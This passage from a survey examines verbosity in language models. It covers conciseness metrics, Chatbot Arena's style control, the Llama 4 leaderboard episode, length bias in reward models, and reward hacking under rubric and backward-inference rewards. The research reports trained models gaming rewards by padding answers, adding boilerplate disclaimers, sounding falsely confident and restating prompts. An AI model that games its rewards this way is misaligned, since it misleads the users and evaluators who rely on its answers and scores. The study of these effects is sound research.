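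On this count, more than half of the surplus is information or explanation, some of which could be new to the user. Redundant text takes up very little space, even though Kabir and colleagues found repetition in many answers, perhaps because they counted any answer that repeated even one sentence. The 18% for irrelevant text is probably out of date, because much of it came from small models that failed to stop in time, such as Phi-3 mini, which averaged 1,672 tokens on a set of questions that people had answered in four.

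The categories are hard to apply. Two annotators who labelled the same 50 responses agreed fairly well (0.76, where 1 is perfect), but they often disagreed about what was redundant. GPT-4o's labels agreed much less with the human labels (0.39).

When Poddar and colleagues told models to give only the minimal answer, the responses became about 60% shorter and, overall, more similar to the reference answers. Some models lost a lot of the content that matched the reference answers, although the researchers describe the loss as marginal. Gemma 2 9B's original responses matched 57% of the reference answers' wording, and its shorter ones matched 37%. Some of the difference may be phrasing, but the model probably also cut some content that belonged in a good answer.

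Both methods need people to decide what the minimal answer is. Ghafari, Kol and colleagues (2025), in *ConCISE*, avoid this by having a language model shorten each answer in three ways: it summarises the answer in new words, picks out the most relevant sentences, and deletes every word it can without changing the meaning. The score is the average share of the original length that remains. If a 100-word answer shrinks to 40, 50 and 60 words, its score is 0.5. (The paper defines the terms in its formula as words removed, which would reverse the scale, but its scores rise with human ratings of conciseness, so they presumably measure words kept.)

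Ghafari and colleagues tested ConCISE on answers to questions based on Wikipedia, along with versions that GPT-4o had padded. Its scores had a rank correlation with human ratings of conciseness of between 0.47 and 0.63, depending on which model did the shortening. When a GPT model rated conciseness directly, the correlation was −0.11. In pairs of answers, ConCISE's choice of the more concise one matched people's at least 90% of the time. Picking the shorter answer might have done as well, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

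ConCISE can detect padding, but it doesn't measure whether an answer contributes anything. A single sentence that restates the user's question is hard to shorten, so it would get a high score.

### Verbosity compensation

People who don't know an answer sometimes talk around it. Zhang, Das and Zhang (*Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, 2024) report similar behavior in language models and call it verbosity compensation. They asked 14 models questions whose correct answers were at most three words long, told them to reply with a short phrase, and counted any reply of more than three tokens as wordy. Wordy replies might repeat the question, list several possible answers, stay vague, or add details or formatting.

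On average, about 35% of replies were wordy. The researchers measured accuracy by recall, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the reply. Recall averaged 12 percentage points lower for wordy replies than for short ones. If anything, this understates the difference in accuracy, because a longer reply has more chances to include the right words.

Zhang and colleagues also measured uncertainty in four models and found that it was higher when replies were wordy. For three open models, they used the probabilities each model assigned to the words in its replies. For the fourth, a closed model, they measured how much its answers varied when they repeated a question.

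One example suggests how uncertainty could produce extra words. Llama 3 8B was asked for the average sentence length in a dataset, and the correct answer was 15.5. The model gave a probability of 48% to starting with "Average" and 18% to starting with "15", and it wrote "Average sentence length: 16.5 words". In the three short, correct replies the paper shows for comparison, the model gave the first token a probability of 92% to 98%. When a model is uncertain of the number, it may start with a word that fits any number and then need more words to finish the phrase.

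These results don't show that wordiness causes errors. A hard question can make a model both uncertain and wrong, and the extra words may be only a symptom of that uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues tried to rule out differences between questions by pooling the replies of all 14 models, and a gap of 6 to 16 points remained. But pooling doesn't rule out those differences if hard questions still produce more of the wordy replies. A better test would compare wordy and short replies among many replies from the same model to the same question.

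The same problem affects their test on longer answers, in which models planned trips through several cities. Llama 3 70B solved 21.8% of the problems when its answer was concise and 4.9% when it was wordy. An answer counted as wordy if any step exceeded ten words, so answers for trips with more cities had more chances to count as wordy, and those trips were probably also harder to plan.

Two of their other results suggest that making a model briefer wouldn't make it more accurate. When they cut Llama 3 8B's wordy replies off after four tokens, recall barely changed, falling from 44.9% to 43.1%. The extra words had rarely contained the answer, but removing them didn't correct the replies. In another test, on a set of exam questions, they replaced their strict instructions with "Answer as concise as possible". The share of wordy replies roughly doubled, from 21% to 39% (calculated from the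 reported averages), and overall recall rose from 55.6% to 61.1%. Some of that rise could come from the extra words matching the answer by luck.

Wordiness and errors don't always go together. In the Stack Overflow study, ChatGPT was wordy on 84% of the popular questions and wrong on 45%. On the unpopular questions it was wordy less often (72%) but wrong more often (58%). Kabir and colleagues suggest that a model adds more detail on popular topics because it has more information about them. A reader therefore can't tell from a long answer's length alone whether the model knows a great deal or doesn't know the answer.

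The correlation is still useful where a short answer is expected. Zhang and colleagues built a system that passes a question to a stronger model whenever a weaker one gives a wordy reply. For the same cost, it was more accurate than choosing between the two models at random.

### Surplus text that helps

A beginner who asks for one line of code may need to know what each part does, and an expert may welcome a warning that prevents a follow-up question. Several of these researchers accept that extra detail can help. Ghafari and colleagues note that explanations in teaching can look redundant and still matter. Borisov and colleagues plan to add prompts where detail helps, so that YapBench won't reward models for being too brief. Poddar and colleagues compare extra text to business class, pleasant but not necessary for the journey, and argue that a user who wants more can ask for it, though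 a beginner may not know what to ask.

Whether the extra text saves time depends on how often it prevents a follow-up question. Suppose reading 100 extra words takes 25 seconds, while writing a follow-up question, waiting for the answer and reading it takes 90 seconds. The extra words save time on average if they prevent a follow-up for more than 25/90, or about 28%, of readers. That could easily be true for beginners but not for experts, in which case no single length is best for both.

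None of these studies measured this, but an experiment could. Researchers would check the claims in a set of long answers and divide the text into Poddar and colleagues' categories. They would then randomly assign beginners and experts to see the minimal answer alone, the minimal answer with either explanations or background, or the full text. Everyone could ask follow-up questions, and the researchers would record total time and whether each person completed the task. Counting follow-up questions alone would be misleading, because a reader who wrongly thinks she has understood won't ask any.

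The researchers could test whether the explanations had taught anything by giving participants a related problem a week later, without the assistant. They could also show everyone the minimal answer and put the rest behind a button. Clicks would show who wants the extra text but not whether it helps them, so the researchers would also need to open it automatically for a random half of the participants. Programming suits such experiments because researchers can run each participant's code to see whether it works, regardless of how much that person liked the answer.

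## What votes reward: Chatbot Arena and the Llama 4 chat model

The best-known public ranking of language models is based on people's opinions of their answers, not on whether the answers work. On the website Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), a user types a request, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names after the vote and ignores votes cast after users learn them.

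In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone can download. Its announcement gave a leaderboard score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". That put it just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. But the downloadable model was a different version. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, the Arena team wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The team published more than 2,000 of the entry's head-to-head comparisons, which it calls battles, and added the downloadable model to the leaderboard. The Decoder (2025) reported that by 12 April the downloadable model ranked 32nd.

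In the published battles, the customised version consistently wrote longer replies with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said in remarks quoted by Willison that it was "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that could reach the top of the Arena, and that the released model had no such tuning. The two versions may have differed in other ways too, so their ranks alone don't show how much of the gap came from style.

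Arena updated its policy that month. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* required companies that enter a model before its public release to confirm in writing that the released version is identical. If the versions differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Since September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, scores from anonymous pre-release testing have carried a "preliminary" label until enough new votes come in.

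These rules make it harder to advertise one model's score and release another. A company can still tune a model to win votes, perhaps with a reward model trained on such votes, as long as it releases that model. It can also test several variants privately and release the one that does best. Arena estimates that pre-release testing adds about 11 points to a model's score and that this gain fades as new votes arrive. An 11-point gain would give a model a win rate of just under 52% against an otherwise equal one.

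### From votes to ratings

Arena converts votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same formula as the reward model but gives each language model a strength β instead of giving each response a score. A program finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, then rescales them so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning and a 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time.

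These ratings don't distinguish between a model that wins with better content and one that wins with longer answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that then ran the site, introduced a correction called style control. It adds four terms to the formula:

*P*(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁*z*₁ + γ₂*z*₂ + γ₃*z*₃ + γ₄*z*₄)

The *z* terms are the differences between the two answers in length, headers, bold text and lists. The γ coefficients measure how strongly votes go with each difference, and the program estimates them together with the strengths. Each difference is relative to the two answers' total:

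*z* = (A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count), then normalised

Before normalising, an answer of 40 tokens against one of 20 gives 0.33, while 520 against 500 gives only 0.02.

In this invented example, the correction reverses a ranking. Model A usually writes longer answers than model B. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example uses one style term, with *z* = 1 when A's answer is longer and *z* = −1 when B's is.

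| | Battles | A's wins | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's answer is longer | 900 | 486 | 54% |
| B's answer is longer | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| All battles | 1,000 | 526 | 52.6% |

Without style control, A leads by 18 points. With it, the two rows of the table give two equations, where *d* = β_A − β_B:

*d* + γ = ln(0.54/0.46) = 0.16

*d* − γ = ln(0.40/0.60) = −0.41

The solution is *d* = −0.12 and γ = 0.28. At equal length, A would win 47% of the time, so B now leads by 21 points. This works because B sometimes wrote the longer answer. If A's answers had always been longer, these votes would not have been enough to separate A's strength from the effect of length.

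### Which models moved

In the 2024 votes, length had a coefficient of 0.249, far above those for lists (0.031), headers (0.024) and bold text (0.019). If normalising means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win 56% of otherwise even battles, an advantage of about 43 points. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because answers with many lists also tend to be long.

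The table shows how five models' overall ranks changed.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

LMSYS also lists Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but the model's overall rank ended where it began, and its rank on hard prompts only moved from fourth to third. Ranks can exaggerate these changes because many models have nearly equal ratings, so a small change in rating can move a model past several others.

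In April 2025 Arena added two more style features, the number of emojis and the tone of the reply. A language model rated tone from very negative to very positive. With these controls, the experimental Maverick dropped in rank and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral replies lost to every tone except negative. This fits the idea that Maverick's style won it votes, though Arena cautions that cheerful answers may also be better.

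### When the voter is a language model

AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. Its length-controlled version also estimates the effect of length by regression, then reports the win rate the model would have if both answers were equally long. LMSYS gives its length term as

tanh((length of A − length of B) / *s*)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the length differences. The function tanh levels off at 1, so an answer one standard deviation longer counts as 0.76 and an answer three standard deviations longer as 0.995. Dubois and colleagues, who introduced the correction in 2024, tested it by telling one GPT-4 model to be concise or verbose. Its uncorrected win rate ranged from 23% to 64%, and its corrected rate from 42% to 52%.

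The correction can work in either direction. Lukassen and colleagues found that 2026 models give padding lower scores, and if such a judge penalized length in general, the correction would raise the scores of wordy models. But the correction doesn't remove the judge's other biases. In September 2026, for example, Arena reported that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do.

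### What the controls also remove

Suppose that in the example with models A and B, A's answers are longer because they include a correct step that B left out, and voters choose them for that step. The votes are the same as before, so the regression still puts B ahead, even though A's extra length was contribution. The regression can't distinguish that step from padding because length is the only property of the answers it includes.

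LMSYS acknowledges the problem and mentions step-by-step explanations for reasoning questions, which could make an answer both longer and better. Hu, Song and colleagues make a similar distinction for LLM judges in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They split a win rate into desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness and doesn't depend on length, and "information mass", which is the amount of information and does depend on length. If they are right, removing the whole effect of length also removes some of the credit for information.

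Style control also misses elaboration that doesn't change the length. If one answer gives three new facts and another restates the request in three ways, both in 80 words without formatting, every *z* is zero. The restatement then loses only if voters notice it is empty.

Randomised trials could separate padding from information, and LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run some on length and formatting.

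### Errors that voters miss

Researchers doubted such ratings before the Llama 4 episode. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained weaker models to imitate ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the imitations close to ChatGPT, but they remained less factually accurate. The same year, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that annotators noticed fewer factual errors when a model worded its answers assertively.

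In July 2026 Arena began checking facts itself. Its system samples battles, extracts the claims that can be verified on the web, and uses search agents to estimate the probability that each is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison. Arena has checked more than 2 million claims this way, and about 87% of those in its main text category were true.

Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' preference scores and their factuality scores. It now offers an optional ranking that gives factuality a weight of 25%. As the weight on factuality increases, OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models rise or hold steady, while Claude and Gemini models fall or hold steady. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fall sharply.

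Voters may have good reasons to prefer a less accurate answer, so the weak correlation doesn't prove that they overlook errors. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* argues that a response with lots of information, 90% of it true, can be more helpful than one with very little information, all of it true. The factual score also has the same weakness as FActScore, because obvious but checkable truths raise an answer's average.

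Preferences follow accuracy much more closely when questions have definite answers, at least when an LLM is the judge. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt ranked models on five benchmarks, once by accuracy and once by a judge's choices between pairs of answers. The correlation between the two rankings was above 0.79. Superficial features mattered in the 60% of pairs where both answers were right or both were wrong. In those pairs, repetitive text shifted the judge's probability of choosing an answer by 52 percentage points, but repetition had no effect when only one answer was right.

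### Ratings that follow expectations

People's ratings can also depend on what they have heard about a model. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each use one of six GPT or Claude models to recreate an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. Each person first read a page that either described the model accurately or presented it as a better or worse one. For example, someone using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5.

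Before using the model, people who had read an inflated description of it rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had read an unfavourable one. Working with the model narrowed this gap but didn't close it. The quality of people's work depended on which model they actually used, and the description had no significant effect.

Morabito and colleagues then looked at which factors predicted how much people's opinions changed. The table shows the change, in standard deviations, that went with a one-standard-deviation increase in each factor.

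| Factor | Change in rated usefulness and ease of use | Change in rated intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Gain in the user's own confidence | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Neither figure for quality is statistically significant. But GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.30, about as well as the human raters agreed with each other, so noise in the scores could hide a real link. The strong link with expectations is also less surprising than it looks, because saying that a model exceeded your expectations is almost the same as saying that your opinion of it improved.

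The paper extends its conclusion to public leaderboards, which is hard to justify for the Arena because its voters don't know which models they are comparing. A model's reputation can influence them only if they recognise its writing. The result applies better to the ratings people give inside a product, where they usually know which model they are using.

### Style and votes since 2025

Arena still uses style control in late 2026. In August 2025 it switched its leaderboard for search models to plain Bradley–Terry, without style control, by default because style affected votes differently there, which implies that style control remained the default elsewhere. In May 2026 Arena also began correcting some votes for two biases, one toward the answer on the left and one toward models from the company whose model wrote the earlier replies in the conversation.

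Votes from 2025 still favoured long answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard on which replies 2,000 tokens longer than their competitor won 67% of the time, and replies 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Controlling for length, formatting and loading time moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and GPT-5 Chat from second to first. Scale AI controlled for loading time because people tended to prefer replies that took longer to load, perhaps associating the wait with more careful thought.

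Liu (2026) analysed a public set of 140,000 Arena battles from between April and July 2025 (dates from LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*). Liu tried to predict the winner of each battle from 11 features of style, such as word count and bold text, without using the meaning of the answers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.656. Word count was the best predictor, and a measure of flattery made no significant difference.

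Some of this could reflect better models writing longer answers, so Liu looked at battles between models with similar win rates. The score fell to 0.585 and the coefficient for word count fell by 76%, which suggests that much of the apparent effect of length came from differences between models. Liu nevertheless concludes that formatting decides close contests, partly because style predicted the winner better than the models' overall win rates did (0.53). But win rates could hardly predict the winner in battles chosen because those rates were nearly equal. A score of 0.585 is also only a little better than guessing, and some of it may be due to content, since the longer or better organised answer may also be more informative.

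## What reward models learn and what training does with it

Among models of similar strength, length only slightly helps predict which answer voters choose. Even a slight preference can matter a great deal once a developer trains on it, because a reward model learns it from people's choices and training then pushes the assistant towards whatever scores highest.

### How much of the reward came from length

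In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gained in training came from response length. They used three sets of preferences: human choices between answers to general questions, upvotes on technical answers, and automatically generated choices between chat replies. For each set, they trained a reward model, then used it to train a version of Llama 7B by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model step by step towards responses that earn more reward.

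One study sorted responses from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards within each bin. If the model's responses after training score no higher than its earlier responses of the same length, the whole gain in reward comes from writing longer responses.

| | General questions | Technical questions | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the data favoured the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
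| Average length before training, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after training on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Length accounted for 98% of the gain on general questions. It mattered less on technical questions, probably because those answers were already close to the maximum length.

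The last row comes from replacing the reward model with 1 − |length/target − 1|, a formula that ignores content. Models trained on it beat the starting model about as often as models trained on the learned reward. Language models judged these comparisons in place of human raters and may have favoured length, but that can't fully explain the result. On general questions, picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time, while the model trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that a penalty for straying from the starting model discouraged repetitive text, so the model learned to write more descriptively, which would mean that some of the extra length was content.

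The data favoured longer responses only slightly, but the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72 among responses to the same prompt. Singhal and colleagues trace this correlation to a small set of easy examples in which the longer response won. Balancing the data by length worked well for technical questions, where the trained model's answers shrank to 148 tokens and beat those from standard training 57% of the time. It failed on chat, where the correlation stayed at 0.62, and on general questions, where the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to guessing.

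### How training amplifies a slight preference

An invented reward with two features shows how this can happen. Let *c* be the number of new, correct claims in an answer and *w* its length in units of 50 words:

*r* = 0.5*c* + 0.25*w*

With this reward, an answer with one extra claim wins 62% of comparisons, and an answer with 50 extra words and the same claims wins 56%.

Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, and β sets the strength of that limit. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the best model under this limit:

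new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(*r*/β)

If the two features follow bell curves and vary independently, the average of each rises by its weight times its variance, divided by β. Suppose β is 0.1, and the starting model's answers have standard deviations of 0.4 claims and 50 words (one unit of length). The average number of claims then rises by 0.5 × 0.16/0.1 = 0.8, and the average length rises by 0.25 × 1/0.1 = 2.5 units, or 125 words.

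| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| New, correct claims | 3 | 3.8 |
| Words | 200 | 325 |
| Words per claim | 67 | 86 |

An extra useful fact raises the reward twice as much as 50 extra words, yet length accounts for 61% of the gain in reward from training. This is because the starting model's answers vary a lot in length but little in how many useful facts they contain, which gives training more variation in length to select on. In the data, an answer with 50 extra words was preferred 56% of the time, but a random answer from the trained model is longer than one from the starting model 96% of the time.

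### Editing one feature at a time

Real answers differ in many ways at once, so a correlation with length doesn't show that length itself raises the score. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this by editing one feature of an answer at a time. GPT-4o rewrote each answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites, rather than the first rewrite with the original, makes it less likely that side effects of rewriting determine the result.

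The researchers made 100 pairs of answers for each of five features and scored them with four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a public preference dataset. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because those answers concerned language-technology research.

| Feature added | Reward models chose it | People chose it |
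|---|---|---|
| Structure, such as lists | 89.5% | About as often |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Flattery | Slightly less often than people | About 50% |

Reward models strongly favoured structure, but so did people, and the two disagreed on only 12.6% of those pairs. The reward models chose jargon slightly less than half the time, but they disagreed with people on more than half of those pairs, so their agreement was no better than chance. Averaged over the five features, the disagreement was 39.4%. Three LLM judges had a different weakness, choosing the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time.

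People's dislike of extra length seems to contradict Goldberg and colleagues, whose evaluators gave padded peer reviews higher scores. Those evaluators each saw only one version, while the participants here saw both and could tell that the longer text said much the same thing. The participants' votes on individual pairs were noisy. Random votes from three people would score 75% on the paper's measure of agreement, and the real judges scored 71.9% on length and 74.1% on flattery. The overall percentages are more informative than the verdicts on single pairs, and some of the disagreement with reward models is noise.

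The edits also changed more than they should have. In one example, the short answer is that exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version adds that people should exercise for at least 30 minutes a day and that stress involves the hormone cortisol, so a reward model might prefer it for these new claims. The vagueness result is better evidence that reward models undervalue contribution, because that edit replaces specific claims with broad ones. But the published example of a vague answer has more headings, which also raise scores.

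### Traces in the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the same features in 2,500 examples from the Skywork data. People had chosen the structured response 65.5% of the time when the other was unstructured, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none.

Training appears to amplify the preference for structure, which rose from 65.5% in the data to 89.5% in the reward models. The same idea doesn't explain the results for jargon, since the preference for it was weaker in the reward models than in the data. People's preference for jargon changed much more, from 54.4% in ordinary data to 20.9% in the edited pairs, probably because jargon in ordinary answers often comes with expertise, while the edit added jargon alone. Training on ordinary answers gives a reward model no way to separate jargon from the expertise people valued.

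Across the edited pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with one reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. These correlations can't show that the imbalances in the data caused the difference. Testing this would require training reward models on data with and without the imbalances.

### Retraining on counterexamples

Bharadwaj and colleagues propose adding counterexamples as a remedy. They took pairs in which neither response had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the response people had rejected, and trained the reward models to keep preferring the other one. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature.

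| Feature | Change in how often reward models chose it | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −30 points | −23 points |
| Jargon | −26 points | −17 points |
| Length | −15 points | −3 points |
| Structure | −10 points | +5 points |
| Flattery | −8 points | +4 points |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance would explain. The 95% confidence interval for length runs from an 18-point fall in disagreement to an 11-point rise.

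GPT-4o generated both the counterexamples and the test edits from similar instructions, so the reward models may have learned to recognise its way of adding jargon. The added feature also appeared only in rejected responses, which could teach a reward model to mark down every long answer, including those that need the length.

### When the bias reverses

Some newer reward models seem to penalise length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school arithmetic problems, where it is easy to change a solution's length without changing its correctness. For each problem, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a wrong solution, a correct one and a wordier version of the correct one, averaging 184, 171 and 477 words respectively. The paper measured how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one.

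An older model did no better than guessing when the solutions had similar lengths, but it usually chose the correct solution when that was the wordy one, so its apparent skill with wordy solutions came from a preference for length. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were less accurate when the correct solution was wordy. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, because developers had curated the newer models' training data to remove a preference for length. The small model might also have introduced mistakes into some of the wordy solutions while expanding them. Lukassen and colleagues found a similar reversal between older and newer LLM judges.

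Their remedy works inside the reward model. Just before it gives a score, a reward model represents the response as a long list of numbers, **h**. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists over wordy correct solutions and over concise ones, and took the difference as the direction that represents wordiness. With that direction scaled to a length of 1 and called **p**, they removed it from every response:

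**h**′ = **h** − (**p** · **h**)**p**

The final score can then no longer depend on how far a response lies along that direction. This reduced the accuracy gap between wordy and concise solutions in both kinds of model, without reducing accuracy on the concise ones.

Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. Training an assistant with these reward models would therefore favor sounding certain, whether or not the certainty was justified.

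### When removing one bias strengthens another

Lamparth and colleagues show that penalizing length can make this worse. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with a modern reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens. The largest penalty cut the average response from 204 tokens to 170. It also raised the model's stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84 and lowered its accuracy on open trivia questions from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, training changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

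Confidence may have risen because hedges take up words, so shorter answers tend to sound surer. If length and confidence have a correlation of −0.3 in the starting model's answers, the amplification formula predicts that removing the length term from the invented reward raises average confidence by 0.25 × 0.3/0.1 = 0.75 standard deviations, even though the reward for confidence is unchanged. The formula doesn't explain the lost accuracy. Accuracy may have fallen because shorter answers mention fewer candidates, and one of those left out might have been right.

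Flattery could be another side effect. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 model responses to people who had described a personal conflict in which other readers judged them to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. However, flattery did not change significantly in the training experiment.

Testing a reward model on a fixed set of responses can miss all of this, because the harm appears only in what the trained assistant writes. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on fixed responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to show success. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on counterexamples but didn't train an assistant with them, so it's still unclear whether that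 method removes the bias or moves it. Lamparth and colleagues recommend training an assistant at least briefly with any corrected reward model, then measuring correctness, length, confidence and flattery together.

Preference training can also raise evaluators' approval of wrong answers, because a confident, made-up explanation may score better than an admission of uncertainty (Wang, Tian and colleagues, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, 2026).

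### Rubrics that reward inclusion

A newer approach replaces the reward model with a rubric, a list of what a good answer to a particular prompt should do. A language model checks each item, and the reward is the weighted share of items the answer satisfies. In principle, this should reward contribution more directly than a general preference does.

But most rubric items reward including something. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) examined medical rubrics that gave 90.2% of the weight to such items, for example listing three symptoms, and only 8.6% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on these rubrics with a reliable grader, then had three leading models rate its answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubrics.

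| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in characters | 2,086 | 5,778 |
| Items asking for content, satisfied | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Items asking for its absence or for correctness, satisfied | 51.6% | 49.6% |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The same judges favoured the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but favoured the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, which rose from 25.6% to 60.4% of the cases that required them. A model can add the same disclaimer to every answer. Specific factual statements, which have to suit each question, rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%.

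The graders sometimes gave credit for elaboration too. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a grader accepted an item that all three stronger models rejected. In about a fifth of them, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim.

Shortening these answers doesn't seem to be enough. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested a version of rubric training that produced answers 42% shorter but no more appropriate to the request. The paper attributes this to adding up separate items, and proposes grouping related criteria so that a judge considers them together. With equal limits on length, this method beat ordinary rubric training in 83% of decided comparisons in medicine and 79% in science.

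Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, instead add a penalty for surplus text. Their reward, called FORK, combines recall (*R*), the share of the rubric that an answer covers, with precision (*P*), the share of its sentences that are both correct and necessary:

reward = (1 + β²)*PR* / (β²*P* + *R*)

Here β sets how much recall matters relative to precision. To decide which sentences are necessary, the method gives each rubric item one credit and divides it equally among the sentences that address it. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold, which a language model sets for each answer.

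If the eight-claim reply about beans has one sentence per claim and the rubric asks for a pressure cooker and soaking, the pressure cooker sentence gets a credit of 1, the two soaking sentences get 0.5 each, and the rest get 0. With a threshold of 0.5, three of the eight sentences count, so *P* is 0.375 and, with β at 1, the reward is 0.55. With a threshold of 0.6, neither soaking sentence counts and the reward falls to 0.22. Repeating good advice can therefore make the model lose credit for the first mention. A two-sentence reply with just the pressure cooker and the soaking would score 1, so the boiling point explanation lowers the reward, as would any useful fact the rubric's writer hadn't thought of.

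In tests on Qwen2.5 7B, FORK produced answers up to 2.6 times shorter than ordinary rubric training did, with similar coverage. The trained model's win rate against the untrained one rose from 10.6% to 68.0% on medical prompts and from 22.1% to 74.1% on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark.

### Rewarding a reply that reveals its prompt

*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reward that needs neither a rubric nor a reference answer. The method, FLIP, has a language model infer the instruction from the response alone. The reward is the word overlap between the inferred and real instructions, calculated as 2*m*/(*a* + *b*), where *m* is the number of words they share and *a* and *b* are their lengths in words.

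A response that ignores the request should lead to a wrong guess about what was asked, and factual errors sometimes do too. If someone asks which animal symbolises the United States and the model answers "pandas", the guess may be a question about China.

Restating the prompt should score very well. The guesses below are invented, for a user who asks, "What is the capital of Australia?"

| Reply | Likely guess at the prompt | Score |
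|---|---|---|
| Canberra. | Name the capital of Australia. | 0.73 |
| The capital of Australia is Canberra. | What is the capital of Australia? | 1 |
| The capital of Australia is Sydney. | What is the capital of Australia? | 1 |
| You want to know the capital of Australia. | What is the capital of Australia? | 1 |

The correct answer alone scores lowest, and a reply with no answer gets the maximum score. GEM would score that reply at zero when given the prompt.

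Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that few responses begin by repeating the instruction, that those which do are often good, and that the guess still depends on the rest of the text. When they inserted a paraphrase of the prompt into rejected responses, FLIP remained more accurate than LLM judges facing attacks designed for those judges. But FLIP was already much more accurate than the judges before the attacks, and restatement may be rare only because no reward has yet encouraged it.

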